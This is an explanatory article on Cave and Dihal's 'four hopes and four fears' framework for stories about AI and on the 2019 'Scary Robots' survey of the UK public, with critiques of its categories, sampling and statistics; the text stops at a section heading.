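# Cave and Dihal's four hopes and four fears about AI, and the "Scary Robots" survey of the UK public

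## Where the framework and the survey came from

The "four hopes and four fears" are a way of sorting the stories people tell about artificial intelligence (AI). Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, researchers at the University of Cambridge, set out the scheme in February 2019 in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They had gone through about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and grouped what they found into four pairs, each with a hope and a matching fear: immortality and inhumanity, ease and obsolescence, gratification and alienation, and dominance and uprising. On their account, the loss of control turns each hope into its matching fear.

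A companion paper from the same year, *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), reported how 1,078 people in the UK responded to the eight hopes and fears. Kate Coughlan worked for the BBC, the UK's public broadcaster, and the market research agency GfK managed the panel of respondents for the BBC.

The two papers share two authors and a vocabulary, but they rest on different evidence. Cave and Dihal took the eight categories from texts and films without polling anyone. The survey then measured reactions to those categories, and respondents could not add a ninth because the questions were multiple-choice.

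Cave and Dihal both worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists study the effects of AI together. The centre's money comes from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder. Cave was the centre's executive director. *AI*, an interview with him in The Long + Short, describes him as a writer, philosopher and former diplomat. Dihal was a postdoctoral researcher at the centre and coordinated research projects.

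### What counts as a narrative, and why it might matter

Cave and Dihal use the word "narrative" broadly. The fullest definition is in the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which they wrote with five colleagues. They borrowed it from the literary theorist Mieke Bal: an "ensemble of texts, images, spectacles, events and cultural artefacts that 'tell a story'". This includes a *Terminator* film, a newspaper article about machine learning, and the 2014 piece in which Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history. "AI" is used just as broadly, for any machine, or hybrid of human and machine, to which someone has ascribed intelligence, as far back as the golden attendants that the god Hephaestus builds in Homer's *Iliad*.

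In the survey, a narrative is just one sentence beginning "AI might", with no plot or characters. A respondent could recognise such a sentence from a conversation at work without having seen any of the films or read any of the books behind the framework.

Cave and colleagues argued that these stories are worth studying because exaggerated hopes and fears about AI both do harm. Inflated expectations can undermine later research and investment, and misplaced trust in AI had already exposed people to manipulation and loss of privacy. Inflated fears can keep people from adopting useful applications, such as better medical diagnosis. Either can also lead to too little regulation, which encourages irresponsible use, or so much that it stifles applications that benefit the public.

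The Royal Society report describes some of the ways misleading stories about AI can do harm. When developers overpromise, they create a bubble of hype, and public confidence suffers when it bursts. While the bubble lasts, money may flow to the research featured in these stories at the expense of other fields, and that research can later lose its funding once the bubble bursts. Policymakers may respond to a misleading narrative because it resonates with voters or because they believe it themselves. False fears also draw attention away from existing problems that are harder to dramatise, such as bias in automated decisions.

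This is plausible, but much of the support for it is historical analogy. The project's organisers invited scientists and practitioners who had lived through the public arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change, and the report presents their recollections as case studies. The nuclear case study includes the 1954 promise by Lewis Strauss, a US official, that atomic electricity would be "too cheap to meter", which critics still cited decades later as an inflated claim. But some participants thought fear had also done some good, because public dread of nuclear accidents had helped to build a concern for safety into the industry. The project's evidence on how science fiction influences AI researchers came from interviews and other qualitative work, and the report listed a large quantitative survey as something still to do.

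Dihal's favourite example of fiction influencing policy is Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, rules of conduct for robots that Asimov invented for short stories, most of which are about the rules going wrong. In *From Homer to HAL*, a University of Cambridge feature on the project, Dihal mentions a 100-page US Navy report that referred to the laws. Parliamentary notes of a talk Dihal gave in November 2017 record a much stronger claim of influence, that the Navy used regulations based on the laws' picture of humans dominating machines.

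### The Royal Society project

The framework was part of a larger project on AI narratives, which the Leverhulme Centre and the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, began together in 2017. The project followed from questions that members of the public had raised when the Society consulted them about machine learning. The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) explained that the dominant stories were about humanlike machines, while real AI included systems built into other systems, such as software that helps doctors detect breast cancer.

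More than 150 people took part in four workshops in Cambridge and London. The first, on 16 May 2017, covered which stories about intelligent machines were most common and where they came from. Cave and Dihal both spoke at it. The second, two weeks later, covered nuclear power, modified crops and climate. The third ran over two days in July 2017, as part of the Leverhulme Centre's annual conference, and covered how narratives shape the technology and what the arts and media contribute. The last, on 3 May 2018, brought in journalists, artists and science communicators to discuss how to talk about AI in public. BBC staff spoke at the third and fourth, though Coughlan is not among the listed speakers.

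The resulting report is dated November 2018, and the Royal Society announced it on 11 December in *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018). The report focuses on the English-speaking West, especially the UK. The announcement contrasted the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat who plays a comparable part in Japanese popular culture. A later project, Global AI Narratives, took up the comparison between regions.

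In the Royal Society report, Cave, Dihal and their co-authors first criticised fiction's tendency to give intelligent machines a human shape. They offered three reasons for it. People take themselves as the model of an intelligent being. People also imagine the machines doing human work, as the translator robot C-3PO does in *Star Wars*. And film and television need actors. Machines with human bodies also acquire a sex, often in exaggerated form, like the muscular Terminator or the conventionally beautiful Ava in the 2014 film *Ex Machina*. Exceptions include E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, which has a distributed system with no body, and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machine Minds govern a whole society. But people who picture robots may worry about robots, and Cave, Dihal and their co-authors warned that debate about the future of work is misguided if it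 considers only robots replacing people one for one.

The second complaint is that popular portrayals of AI in English tend to exaggerate either its benefits or its dangers. The report traces the exaggerated hopes to an idea of AI as a master technology, one that amplifies the intelligence behind every other human achievement. The dangers are exaggerated because stories need conflict, and a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull plot. If that is right, the number of dystopias reflects the needs of storytelling at least as much as anyone's considered view of the risks. That is a good reason to survey the public rather than infer its opinions from films.

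Control came up repeatedly in the workshop discussions. Whether people saw the technology in a good or bad light seemed to depend on how much control they felt they had over it. In support, the report cites an analysis of a database of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. It also cites the Royal Society's earlier public dialogue on machine learning, where the same theme had come up. The subtitle analysis shows that screenwriters often return to the subject, but it does not show that control separates each hope from its fear.

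The report also describes the framework in plain words, without setting out the eight labels as pairs. It lists longer lives, freedom from work, the gratification of desires and new means of defence as the extreme hopes, and calls the fears their "flipsides". It credits this scheme to a presentation at the workshops and refers readers to a summary Cave and Dihal had published in *Nature* earlier in 2018. The categories were therefore in circulation months before the article usually credited with them.

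### "Out of kilter with reality"

*Scary Robots* opens by citing *AI in the UK*, an April 2018 report by a committee of the House of Lords, the UK's upper chamber. The report concluded that many of the hopes and fears then attached to AI were "out of kilter with reality". The committee had discussed a world without work and machines far cleverer than people, but it thought the real opportunities and risks were more mundane, though still pressing. Cave and colleagues took the committee's conclusion as a sign that communication about AI was going wrong, and quoted the AI researcher Margaret Boden making a similar point.

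The remark is a judgement by politicians about the technology of 2018, made after they received 223 written submissions and heard from 57 witnesses. The witnesses disagreed about who was to blame. Many AI researchers blamed Hollywood and a sensational press, and Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* told the committee that putting "robots" or "artificial intelligence" in a headline would reliably double an article's clicks. Others blamed the researchers. The statistician David Spiegelhalter asked why they were not working with the media to get the right stories published, and two academics accused scientists of exaggerating AI's potential in order to win grants.

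The committee is also not an entirely independent source for the survey paper, because researchers at the Leverhulme Centre helped to brief the committee before they quoted it. Six committee members visited the centre on 16 November 2017, where Cave introduced the session and Dihal spoke about Asimov. Dihal's colleague Sarah Dillon told them that the real issues were less about malevolent machines than about machines that were incompetent or whose values were out of line with society's. The committee later wrote something similar, though the visit was one afternoon in a long inquiry and the committee may well have reached the same view without it.

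A survey of attitudes could not show whether the Lords were right. It can measure how many people fear an uprising of machines, but whether they are wrong to fear it depends on what the machines will do. Cave and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty, noting that even experts disagree widely about AI's potential and that what counts as an extreme view depends on one's own views.

### How Cave and Dihal chose the 300 works

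The authors' published summaries of their method are brief. The abstract of *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* refers to a survey of 300 fictional and non-fictional works. *Scary Robots* adds that the portrayals were Anglophone and Western. Dihal later put the number at "around 300" and described the categories as the hopes and fears most common in those works. These three accounts contain no rule for including a work, no procedure for assigning it to a category, and no check in which a second reader independently coded the same material.

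The fiction cited in the article includes the ancient Greek epic *Argonautica*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the first two *Terminator* films and episodes of the television series *Black Mirror*. The non-fiction includes books by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, a consultancy's report on AI in healthcare and a 2016 White House report. The article evidently uses "Anglophone" loosely, since Čapek wrote in Czech.

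The article is a Perspective, a format that journals use for argument and synthesis, and readers do not usually expect one to include a coding manual. Its three hundred works give broad support for the claim that these eight ideas recur. But without counts or an explanation of how the works were chosen, they don't show that one hope is more common than another, or that two other readers would have arrived at the same four pairs.

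### From the categories to the BBC survey

*AI reflections in 2019* (Rich, Rudin and colleagues, 2020) collects answers from people who had written for *Nature Machine Intelligence* the previous year. Asked there about feedback on the hopes and fears article, Dihal replied that its categories had informed a BBC survey of the British public's perceptions of AI. Cave and Dihal then worked with Coughlan to present the results at a 2019 conference on AI, ethics and society, and that presentation became *Scary Robots*.

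The February 2019 article already cites the survey paper, so the BBC must have been working from the categories before they appeared in the journal. It may have learned of them through the workshops or the *Nature* summary.

*Scary Robots* gives no date for the fieldwork, but 2018 is the best guess. The survey took place no later than the start of 2019, because the paper's reference list includes web pages retrieved on 16 January 2019 and the companion article was out by 11 February. It cannot be much earlier than the workshops, which began in May 2017, and the paper compares its sample with 2017 figures from the communications regulator Ofcom. Whatever the exact date, few respondents could have held a conversation with a capable AI system when they gave their views, several years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

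The title "Scary Robots" comes from one of the 622 answers to a survey question about how people would describe AI to a friend. The phrase combines the fear and the humanoid body criticised in the Royal Society report.

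## The eight hopes and fears, and the argument about control

The four hopes build on one another, and each has a corresponding fear. In Cave and colleagues' summary, people want to stay alive and healthy, then to escape drudgery, then to fill their free time with what they enjoy, and finally to have enough power to protect the life they have gained.

### The four pairs

Immortality is the hope of living much longer, and Inhumanity is the fear that people will lose their identity in the attempt by becoming more machine than human. The hope covers personalised medicine and drug discovery, as well as *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, a book by Ray Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman. "White Christmas", a 2014 episode of *Black Mirror* that Cave and Dihal cite, can illustrate the fear. In it, a company copies a woman's mind and makes the copy run her house. The copy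 remembers being a person and could exist indefinitely, but it is used as a household appliance.

Ease is the hope for a life free of work, and Obsolescence is the fear of becoming redundant. In the film *WALL·E* (2008), the passengers of a spaceship lie in hovering chairs while robots do everything for them. In Jack Williamson's bleaker 1947 story "With Folded Hands", robots take over all the work in a town and forbid people anything that might hurt them, leaving them little to do but sit. Cave and colleagues explain Obsolescence as being put out of work, but "redundant" can also describe people like these, who have no need of wages but lack a purpose.

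Gratification is the hope that AI can fulfil people's desires, and Alienation is the fear that people will become redundant to each other because they prefer machines. Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) shows the attraction. A lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, which is funny, attentive and always available. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) takes the fear further, with people who live alone in underground rooms and find meeting in person distasteful.

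Dominance is the hope that AI offers power over others, chiefly through new means of defence, and Uprising is the fear that this power will turn against the people who built it. *The Terminator* (1984) contains both, since its defence network, Skynet, starts a nuclear war against humanity. The hope appears without the fear in the *Argonautica*, where a bronze giant called Talos guards Crete by hurling rocks at approaching ships and never turns on the island.

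Obsolescence and Alienation are easy to confuse because both fears involve people becoming redundant. Obsolescence is the fear that employers will no longer need you, while Alienation is the fear that your friends will no longer need you, or that you will no longer need them. Cave and colleagues blurred this distinction in the wording of their survey and listed the mistake among its limitations.

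Alienation also resembles Inhumanity, but it changes a person's ties to others rather than the person. Someone with many implants and a close family faces at most Inhumanity, while someone without implants who talks only to a chatbot faces Alienation. Later summaries don't always distinguish the two. *Public sentiments on the fourth industrial revolution* (2024) renames Inhumanity "Dehumanization" and describes it as people abandoning their values and emotions, which could happen to Forster's cave-dwellers without any change to their bodies.

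A single work can also fit several categories. In "Be Right Back", another *Black Mirror* episode on Cave and Dihal's reference list, a widow orders an artificial copy of her dead partner. The copy is a kind of survival for him and a companion for her, but it disappoints as both.

### How a hope is supposed to become a fear

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal describe each hope and its parallel fear as "mediated by the notion of control". They also write that the hopes contain "inherent instabilities", because whatever it takes to fulfil a hope also makes a dystopia possible.

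Dihal explained the reasoning more fully in a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education. A perfect companion has to understand moods, and a robot soldier has to judge who is an enemy, so people imagine machines with humanlike qualities. But those qualities also give a machine the autonomy to choose not to do what its makers hoped for. Whether the hope or the fear comes true depends on whether people can keep such a machine under control.

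The step from ability to autonomy is the weak one. It works for Skynet and for the operating system in *Her*, which eventually leaves its user, but much less well for drug discovery, where software can find a promising molecule without anything resembling a will of its own. The claim about instabilities is more modest and avoids this problem, but a great many technologies make some bad outcome possible. Control therefore has to explain more of why these particular hopes go with these particular fears.

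Cave and Dihal have also offered a different explanation. Their 2018 *Nature* essay, which the website Brewminate republished as *Ancient dreams of intelligent machines*, retells a probably apocryphal story about the philosopher René Descartes. Grieving for his daughter Francine, Descartes has a clockwork copy of her made and takes it to sea in a casket. The sailors force the casket open, the mechanical child sits up to greet them, and they throw it overboard. Cave and Dihal comment that people build such machines to overcome natural limits, and that the machines repel others because they are unnatural. Nobody in the story loses control of the machine, and the hope and the fear belong to different people.

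### Whether "control" means the same thing in all four pairs

Uprising clearly involves a loss of control, since people give an order and the machine does something else. *Public sentiments on the fourth industrial revolution* places the loss of human control under Dominance and Uprising, but describes Inhumanity and Alienation without mentioning it.

The machines of "With Folded Hands" are harder to classify. They are instructed to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, but they guard people so thoroughly that they ignore almost everything people ask of them. The autopilot in *WALL·E* defies the ship's captain because it is following a centuries-old order never to return to Earth. In both works, the machines follow an instruction that the people living with them cannot change. People still lose control, but because of a badly chosen goal rather than a rebellion.

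Ordinary unemployment doesn't fit even this looser sense. When a company buys software to do a clerk's job, the company controls the software, and the clerk never did. Control could still matter over a longer period, as society comes to depend on its machines. Cave and Dihal's reference list includes a version of this argument, the 1995 manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski wrote that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. Eventually the decisions would become too complex for people to make, and people would depend on the machines too much to switch them off. Forster had imagined much the same arrangement in 1909, in which "in theory the Machine was still the creation and the implement of man". In Cambridge Alumni Magazine's *Always on my mind*, Cave makes a milder point about navigation apps.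 He says that each technical advance brings "both power and dependence", and that people can now always find their way but have forgotten how to find it from the moss on a tree.

With Alienation, the machine may do exactly what its user wants, and the user may go on wanting it. It is more plausible that people lose control over what everyone else does than over their own desires, and the claim about desires is a psychological one that needs its own evidence. If my friends all prefer their AI companions, my own restraint won't bring them back. In *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of romantic relationships with conversational AI, some participants worried that people would come to favour AI partners for their convenience. Two others pointed out that a company can shut down the service, change its policies or discontinue the model, and they compared losing an AI partner this way to the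 death of a loved one. In that case the machine is entirely under the control of the company rather than the user.

Inhumanity may be the hardest of the four fears to explain as a loss of control. Suppose someone freely chooses every enhancement, each one works as advertised, and the resulting being no longer cares about anything the original person cared about. No machine has disobeyed, and whether anyone has lost control depends on whether the original person still exists, which is the question the fear raises.

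"Control" therefore covers several things: a machine's obedience, the ability to change its goals or do without it, power over other people, and power over one's own life. In each pair, people no longer decide something they wanted to decide, so that much of Cave and Dihal's argument holds up. But they lose control in different ways, and a remedy for one fear may do nothing for another. A reliable off switch would deal with Skynet but would not help the clerk, because the company does not want to use it.

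Dominance raises a further difficulty, because power over others is a hope only for those who hold it. Everyone else has reason to fear a weapon even when its owner controls it perfectly. Cave and colleagues partly accept this, noting that powerful new weapons may create anxiety whichever country owns them, and that people may not identify with "their" military. Work raises the same difficulty, because one change can bring ease to the employer and obsolescence to the employee.

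The 1975 film *The Stepford Wives*, in which husbands replace their wives with obedient robots, is perhaps the clearest counterexample. *Gender imaginaries in sci-fi and real-life AI* (2026) interprets the film and its 2004 remake as stories about women's confinement to domestic service and male control over female bodies. In the 1975 film, the robots work as intended, and the horror comes from successful control.

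### What the eight categories leave out

All four fears assume that AI is very good at what it does, so there is no obvious place for accidents, such as a wrong diagnosis or a car that fails to detect a pedestrian. Bias doesn't fit naturally either. Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, gives the example of a recruiting tool at Amazon that learned from past data to prefer men for technical jobs. No one was seeking dominance, and the tool was not rebelling. Surveillance could go under Dominance, as a form of power over others, but the survey described that category only as military strength and smarter weapons.

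Later evidence suggests that these omissions matter to the public. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected fears and hopes from 330 people, a sample representative of the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and political views, and grouped the answers into themes. The most common fear was reduced employment (144 mentions), which is plainly Obsolescence. AI becoming uncontrollable had 49 mentions, and weaker social connections had 11. But five themes do not clearly fit any of the eight categories: irresponsible use by countries or businesses (66 mentions), misinformation (55), opaque decisions (27), bias (26) and loss of privacy (17). Together they account for 191 of the 493 fears counted, or nearly two-fifths.

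The hopes match Cave and Dihal's categories no better than the fears do. The people surveyed hoped for better access to information (50 mentions), more innovation (40) and new jobs created by AI (22). The hope for new jobs is the opposite of what one would expect from the Ease and Obsolescence pair. None of the hopes corresponds to Dominance. The comparison is limited because these people answered about six years after Cave and Dihal published, and some of their worries may have been less common in 2019.

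Cave and Dihal could fairly reply that they were cataloguing the stories people tell, not offering a complete list of risks. If biased software rarely comes up in three hundred works, a faithful summary of them should give it little space. Cave and colleagues also warned that picturing AI as a robot could draw attention to armed killer robots and away from algorithmic bias, and they suggested research on stories about aspects of AI outside the eight categories. The omissions do more damage when someone treats the eight categories as a full account of what people hope and fear.

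### Machines that designers make female

Rachel Adams published a direct response within months. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* (Adams, 2019) traces a short history of stories about artificial women, then turns to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. The title plays on Lester del Rey's story "Helen O'Loy", which appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in December 1938, as Strange Horizons notes. In the story, two men build a robot housekeeper, who falls in love with one of them and becomes an ideal wife.

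Adams's first conclusion is that people's hopeful and fearful reactions cannot readily be separated when a machine is female. Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, makes this plausible because she deceives the young programmer sent to test her with the same charm that makes her desirable to him, so the hope and the fear are present together. On its own, this conclusion adds to Cave and Dihal's account without contradicting it, because they already think that each hope has its fear built in.

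In her second conclusion, Adams argues that companies give AI a female character to reconcile the opposing hopes and fears, drawing on traditional ideas of femininity. On this view, a machine that might seem threatening becomes acceptable because it sounds like someone users expect to be helpful and deferential. If that is right, gender is one way people reassure themselves that they are in control, and the scheme of eight hopes and fears doesn't cover it. But Adams's evidence is a reading of stories and products, which can't rule out the simpler commercial explanation that companies choose the voices their customers like.

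Adams also asks whose hopes these are, because a neutral word like "gratification" hides the inequalities of power in the stories. A man who builds an ideal wife will not feel the same about the project as a woman who watches him do it. Cave and Dihal's *The Whiteness of AI* (2020) takes up a related question and argues that imagining machines as white allows people of colour to vanish from the utopia altogether. The article was not a reply to Adams, but it treats race much as Adams had treated gender, as something that determines whose hopes are represented.

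### Whether the stories are about AI at all

Isabella Hermann, a researcher in Berlin, objects to the way Cave and Dihal use fiction. Hermann (2020) first made the objection in *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, a one-page piece in the journal that had published their article. Citing Cave and Dihal, Hermann described the idea that science fiction belongs to a larger body of "AI narratives" that shape research, public acceptance and political decisions. Hermann reads *Ex Machina* as a film about suppression and deception in a male-dominated world.

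In the longer article of 2021, Hermann argues that stories need characters who want things, so writers give machines intentions, feelings and bodies whether or not any real machine could have them. An AI makes a convenient villain, victim or hero because a writer can adjust it to suit the plot. Hermann also reads these machines as metaphors. The abandoned robot boy in Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* represents human cruelty and the fear of abandonment, and VIKI, the computer in *I, Robot* that decides to sacrifice some people for the good of humanity, is a criticism of crude utilitarian thinking. Skynet expresses the helplessness of individuals before structures much larger than themselves. In *AI, science fiction and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, published by Elephant in the Lab, Hermann later described Skynet as a metaphor for inhumane institutions and ideologies.

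If drama needs machines that rebel, how often they appear in fiction is weak evidence about whether capable machines tend to become uncontrollable.

Hermann explicitly disagrees with Cave and Dihal on a narrower point, their claim that stories about intelligent machines should broadly reflect the actual state and possibilities of the technology. Hermann thinks this is a reasonable demand of science communication but a bad one of art, which would lose many of its meanings if it had to be accurate. One of Hermann's examples of confusing the two is *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary about machine consciousness that Cave and Dihal's own research centre helped to make. In it, a child actor plays an AI trying to get out of a laboratory, and Hermann objects that this obscures the fact that people build these systems.

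The criticism of the accuracy demand seems right, but it weakens the categories less, for two reasons. Cave and Dihal said that the perceptions they describe may be quite detached from the real technology, so they were not using *The Terminator* as a forecast. Their sources also include Kurzweil's predictions and a White House report, both meant literally. Hermann also argues that the risks worth discussing are scoring, nudging, discrimination, exploitation and surveillance by governments and companies, and that machines with a will of their own are a distraction. The literary argument doesn't depend on this judgement, which concerns technology as it stood in 2021 and needs checking again as AI systems do more without supervision.

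Heffernan's *Orga is not Mecha* (2023) makes a similar argument against literal readings and adds that fiction and AI research influence each other. Heffernan says AI scientists convinced Stanley Kubrick of their own story about intelligent machines when he was making *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A survey of three hundred works that includes both fiction and experts' predictions may therefore count the same idea twice, once from the scientist and once from the film.

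### Stories from the English-speaking West

Cave and colleagues acknowledge that the eight categories come from Anglophone Western portrayals, and they recommend testing them elsewhere and developing "further frameworks". The second recommendation is more important, because a researcher who tests the eight categories in another country can learn whether people there recognise them, but not which ideas they would have raised themselves.

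Some of the pairs may depend on where the stories come from. Cave and colleagues cite evidence that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about having AI as a friend. If so, Alienation may be a less obvious counterpart to Gratification there than in Britain. In 2022, *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said there was still little literature on how people outside the English-speaking world imagine AI, though interest was growing.

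## What the UK survey asked and what it found

GfK's panel had more than 20,000 members, chosen to match the UK population in geography and key demographics. All of them were invited to take the survey, and roughly one in twenty (1,078 people) completed it. Cave and colleagues then weighted the answers to match the sample to the population. Weighting can correct for having too few young people, for example, but it can't remove every difference between people who accept an invitation and people who ignore it. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes a later UK survey that used a probability-based panel, which recruits its members by random selection.

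The respondents were not unusually nervous about technology. Most owned a smartphone (78%), and only 1% chose "technology scares me" as the best description of technology's role in their lives.

### The questions and the eight statements

Everyone received the questions in the same order. The first two were about devices and technology in general, and the third was about whether people had heard of AI. The 11% who said no and the 4% who didn't know answered no more questions. That left about 916 people, so the later results describe people who had heard of AI rather than the whole population.

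Those who remained described AI in their own words and then read a working definition of it as computer systems that do things normally requiring human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating. They then saw the eight statements in random order, without labels marking them as hopes or fears, and said which ones they had heard in the media or in conversation. After that, they rated each statement from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), rated how likely it was to come true on another ten-point scale, and said whether they thought it would affect them personally in their lifetime.

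The table gives the statements, lightly shortened, with the main results. "Likely" means a score of 8 to 10. The table leaves out the many people who answered between 4 and 7 on either scale.

| Narrative | "AI might..." | Recognition | Excited | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | revolutionise medicine, treatment and drugs so that we could live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
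| Inhumanity | enhance our bodies so much that we become more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | make daily life easier because we could ask computers to do more tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | make us over reliant on machines, replacing the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification | become the perfect friend, there to listen whenever we need and ready for our every desire | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
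| Alienation | cater to our desires so well that we prefer AI interaction to human interaction | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | help strengthen our military power because it could provide smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

The two statements about automation were the best known, and only 6% of respondents had heard none of the eight. More people had heard of Uprising than of Dominance, but more thought Dominance likely. Ease was the only statement that a majority expected to affect them in their lifetime, and this was true in every age group (52% to 58%).

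The wording explains some of the differences. Cave and colleagues point out that four statements describe an extreme threshold, such as living forever or having the perfect friend, while others describe gradual change, such as an easier life. The extreme statements scored lower on recognition and likelihood. Someone who expects AI to find new drugs but not to abolish death has no good way to answer the Immortality question. The Ease statement is mild enough that someone could agree with it because of a voice assistant.

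"Scary Robots" acknowledges a mistake in the Obsolescence statement, which mentions relationships and socialising as well as jobs. Survey designers call this a double-barrelled question, and the Pew Research Center warns that the answers are often hard to interpret. The 51% who were concerned may have been thinking of their jobs, their friends or a general dependence on machines, so the figure does not measure fear of unemployment. Respondents still treated Obsolescence and Alienation differently, since 55% had heard of Obsolescence and only 20% had heard of Alienation.

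### How people described AI

Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, and 622 answered. They found a plausible definition in 42% of the answers, in which computers do something like thinking, learning or making decisions. This was better than they had expected. They also found that 156 people (25%) mentioned robots, which they considered less accurate because many robots are not very intelligent and AI does not need a body.

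The paper's abstract gives the first result as "42% of respondents", which overstates it. Forty-two per cent of 622 is about 261 people, roughly a quarter of the full sample. Nearly 300 people who had heard of AI gave no description, and many of them probably weren't sure what to write.

About 12% of the answers included a hope or a fear about AI, and 7.7% expressed anxiety. Of the anxious answers, 36 were little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy". Cave and colleagues take these answers to suggest that a significant minority see AI as inevitably or inherently bad. A single word is weak evidence for this, because a person who calls AI creepy may also think it useful, or may have a particular film in mind.

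However, only 14 respondents mentioned fiction at all. The title they named most often was Spielberg's film *A.I.*, with six mentions, against two for *The Terminator*. This doesn't show that fiction has little influence, because respondents weren't asked where their ideas came from. "Scary Robots" recommends interviews to find out.

### Feeling unable to influence AI

The survey's last statement was that the respondent could influence how AI develops, and 61.8% disagreed. When asked why, about 30% of them said they lacked the technical knowledge, and almost as many (29.6%) said nobody wanted their opinion. "Who is going to ask me?" wrote one. Others thought the technology would advance whatever anyone did, or that companies would go ahead regardless. Some also doubted governments, which one respondent thought "too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence". A more hopeful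 respondent suggested that consumers might have some influence together if they chose AI products carefully.

Many older people said they were too old to be heard or to be affected. Only 58 people explained why they thought none of the eight statements would affect them, and about half of them mentioned age, the most common reason. But older people in general did not feel this way. Of those aged 55 and over, 58% expected Ease to affect them, slightly more than in the younger groups.

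The authors grant that individuals would understandably feel unable to steer a large technical industry. The survey didn't compare AI with another industry, and the same people might have answered much the same way about banking or aviation, so the 61.8% may have little to do with AI. The respondents' explanations are more informative than the percentage, because several of them concern being ignored, which a government or company could do something about.

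The question behind this result was about influence over how AI develops, so the result is weak evidence for the argument that loss of control turns hopes into fears. Someone can feel powerless over an industry and still expect its machines to do exactly as they are told.

### Differences by gender, class and age

Men were more likely than women to have heard of the Dominance (36.9% against 22.8%), Uprising (48.0% against 39.3%) and Immortality (22.0% against 14.9%) narratives. Cave and colleagues suggest that this is because science fiction was aimed at adolescent boys for most of its history. That may be part of the explanation, but the gap was widest for Dominance, which people could easily have met in news about drones and defence. The paper also found no significant difference between men and women for Inhumanity and Alienation, which are staples of science fiction too.

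The researchers compared two standard British social class groupings, ABC1 for people with more education and higher incomes and C2DE for people with less. The ABC1 group was more familiar with Ease (56.2% against 47.9%) and Uprising (47.1% against 38.7%). The Uprising result surprised the researchers because tabloid newspapers often illustrate even routine stories about AI with pictures of the Terminator.

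Respondents aged 55 and over were more familiar with Immortality, Ease and Dominance than those aged 35 to 54.

These differences are all in what people had heard. Cave and colleagues publish no breakdown of excitement or concern by gender or class, so the survey can't show whether women were more worried than men.

The paper also misstates its rule for deciding which differences to report. It says that the results described have a p-value of 0.05 "or higher", which is almost certainly a mistake for "or lower". A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if chance alone were at work. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that researchers call a result significant when its p-value is at or below the cut-off. If about half of the 916 people were women, each of the three gender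 gaps is more than two and a half times its standard error, which puts its p-value well below 0.05.

The paper makes a more common mistake when it describes the threshold as a less than 1 in 20 chance that a result is noise. Greenland and colleagues list this among the standard misinterpretations, because the calculation assumes that chance is at work and so can't be used to find how probable that is. The mistake matters a little here because eight narratives and three ways of dividing the sample make up to 24 comparisons, and about one of those would pass the test by luck even if no groups differed. The 14-point gender gap for Dominance is large enough that this isn't a concern, but the smaller gaps are less certain.

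### Whether the hopes really excited people

According to Cave and colleagues, two of the eight narratives, Ease and Immortality, produced more excitement than concern. The difference was clear for Ease, with 29% excited and 13% concerned. For Immortality, 25% were excited and 21% concerned, and this four-point difference could be due to chance in who answered the survey.

The ordinary margin of error for a survey doesn't settle this, because both percentages come from the same people and both could be off. Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, give the formula for the gap between two answers in one sample:

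margin = 1.96 × √[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) ÷ n]

With p₁ = 0.25 and p₂ = 0.21, the part in round brackets comes to 0.4584. The margin is 4.4 percentage points for n = 916, and would still be 4.0 if all 1,078 people had answered. The formula also assumes a simple random sample, and Le and colleagues note that the error is usually larger in surveys with weights and more complicated designs. So the survey shows that people were divided about Immortality, and only Ease was clearly more exciting than worrying.

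The average score for Immortality is also hard to reconcile with these percentages. The paper gives it as 7 out of 10, which could be as low as 6.5 before rounding. Even if the 25% who were excited had all answered 10 and the 21% who were concerned had all answered 3, the remaining 54%, whose answers lay between 4 and 7, would need to average more than 6.2, so most of them would have to have answered 6 or 7. If the excited and concerned groups had instead averaged 9 and 2, the middle group would need an average of 7.1, which is impossible because none of them answered above 7.

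The same problem is more serious for Gratification. Its published average of 6 is above the scale's midpoint of 5.5, on the excited side, but nearly three times as many people were concerned as excited, and the paper treats it as one of the hopes that worried people. The averages don't look like medians either, since Uprising has an average of 3 although only 45% of people scored it 3 or lower. The percentages are the better guide because they at least agree with the paper's text.

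### Majorities that the tables do not contain

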